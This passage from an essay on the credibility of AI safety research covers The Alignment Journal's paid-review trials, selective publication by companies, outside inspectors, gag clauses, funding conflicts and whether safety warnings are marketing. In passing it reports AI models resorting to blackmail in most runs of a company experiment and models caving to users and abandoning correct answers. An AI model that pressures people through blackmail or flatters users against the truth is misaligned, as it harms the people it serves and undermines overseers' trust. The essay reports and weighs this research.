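A reviewer who needs another week to turn a standard review into an excellent one loses $100 but gains $500, so the formula rewards care more than speed for a paper this long. Two standard reviews and one excellent one on these terms would cost $2,700, close to the average of about $3,000 per paper that the founders consider reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on reviews would add 1.5% to 6%.

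#### The trials

The founders had already learned from two rounds of conference proceedings. For the first ILIAD conference, in 2024, the organisers asked authors to review one another's papers and assigned the papers at random. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel report that reviewers often received work outside their expertise, and that publishing nine papers took more than eight months. They were still satisfied with the number and overall quality of the submissions.

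For ODYSSEY, the 2025 meeting, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper and $300 per review, the cost was about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference. Payment may have helped with the first reports, but so may the conference deadline. The organisers had feared disputes over the reviewer abstracts but saw very few. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet sent the payments or asked reviewers about them, so their account is weak evidence of whether the money improved the reviews.

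#### Risks and present status

The Alignment Journal's founders name several risks of paying reviewers. Reviewers may quarrel with editors over what counts as excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may reward their friends, and outsiders may see the payments as one more way for researchers to collect charitable money. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal plans to let reviewers direct the money to a nonprofit. The journal has also warned that if it is run poorly, it could create a bottleneck where people compete for status, or waste researchers' time. It promises to publish its turnaround times and author satisfaction, and to continue only if the community responds positively.

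MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit. The journal's website has since listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled, and no published papers. Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper. It's too early to know whether the journal will be fast or respected.

The Alignment Journal's scope also limits how much it can help the field's reputation. It seeks claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, and it declines most benchmark papers and tests of model behaviour that make no conceptual advance. It would probably reject the sycophancy benchmark without review, though it might consider a theory of why training on answers people can't check produces agreeable models. The blackmail experiment could face the same objection, so the studies that produce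 the most alarming headlines may never go through the journal's review.

The journal doesn't expect to review work on ethics, governance or the effects of AI on society for now, so it will do little to close the divide between safety and ethics researchers. But it requires authors to give more serious caveats more prominence, for instance by putting them in the abstract, and that rule would help in any field.

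### Who pays and who may speak

Accurate papers can mislead as a group when an employer chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, passes six and publishes papers only on those six. Every paper could pass strict review, and readers still wouldn't know that the company failed the other four tests. A researcher who presents one of the papers may be honest and unaware of the failures.

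Listing all ten tests publicly before running them would expose the gap. Outside inspectors can also help. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, 80,000 Hours discussed a redacted METR report on whether Anthropic's AI is close to improving itself. The public learns less from a redacted report than from a full one, but more than from results a company selects itself.

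Contracts can also stop people from speaking. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed "fresh clauses gagging staff" among the previous month's developments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

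Such limits make silence hard to interpret. If 50 employees say nothing about a safety problem, they may see no problem or be unable to discuss it. Those who do speak often have permission or are leaving, as Coxon was in September 2026, and neither group is typical. A company could make its researchers more credible by publishing the rules on what they may say, including whether they may publicly disagree with the company.

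Conflicts of interest are less obvious when the funding comes from nonprofits. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds both research and many of the programmes that recruit researchers. The Alignment Journal is funded by two philanthropic funds that support AI safety and receives in-kind help from the company NTT Research. Its founders expect funders to influence how it develops. At least four of its seven advisers have ties to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including Christiano through the OpenAI Foundation. Advisers don't normally handle papers, and one can serve as an ombudsman for complaints against editors. But critics who already think the field is too closely connected will probably want an ombudsman from outside it.

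If a field this small refused all connected money and people, it would have few reviewers and little funding, so disclosure is a more realistic minimum. The sycophancy team could state in its paper and at the start of a talk who paid for the work, whether an employer approved the text, and whether the team left out results at someone's request.

### Whether warnings are marketing

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn of AI's dangers to advertise how powerful their products are, or to bring about regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win such regulations.

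*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) makes a third version of the charge, that the word "safety" can make harmful products look respectable. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job application for reasons linked to the applicant's gender or race. If the software has no bugs and resists hackers, a company could call it safe. But unless the system explains its decision, the applicant may never find out about the discrimination, let alone prove it. Deepak P. takes the enthusiasm of technology executives as a sign that this idea of safety doesn't threaten their business.

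The essay mostly discusses governments and companies around the first AI safety summit, in late 2023, and it applies less well to technical researchers. Deepak P. complains that the safety debate rarely mentions making AI systems more transparent, but interpretability is one of the largest topics in technical safety research. Still, a map of a model's internal activity does little to help the rejected applicant, who needs a reason for the decision and a way to challenge it.

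The main reply to the charge that safety warnings are marketing is that many of the people who give them have nothing to sell. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described the dangers years before any company had a chatbot to promote, and some employees have left well-paid jobs to give the same warnings. Anthropic's report that its own model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs also seems unlikely to attract cautious business customers. But the report showed competitors' models doing the same, and Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes such problems most seriously, so publishing the result may have helped its reputation.

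A warning can also work as an advertisement, even if the speaker doesn't intend it to. METR's chart, for example, led a Reddit user to ask how to invest in OpenAI.

Motives are a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but they can't settle whether it's true. A company that profits from a warning may still be right, even when a critic with no financial interest disagrees. Specific claims are easier to check than general ones. An outsider can do little to check "our next model could be dangerous", but can rerun a published test that found a model giving up correct answers 17% of the time.
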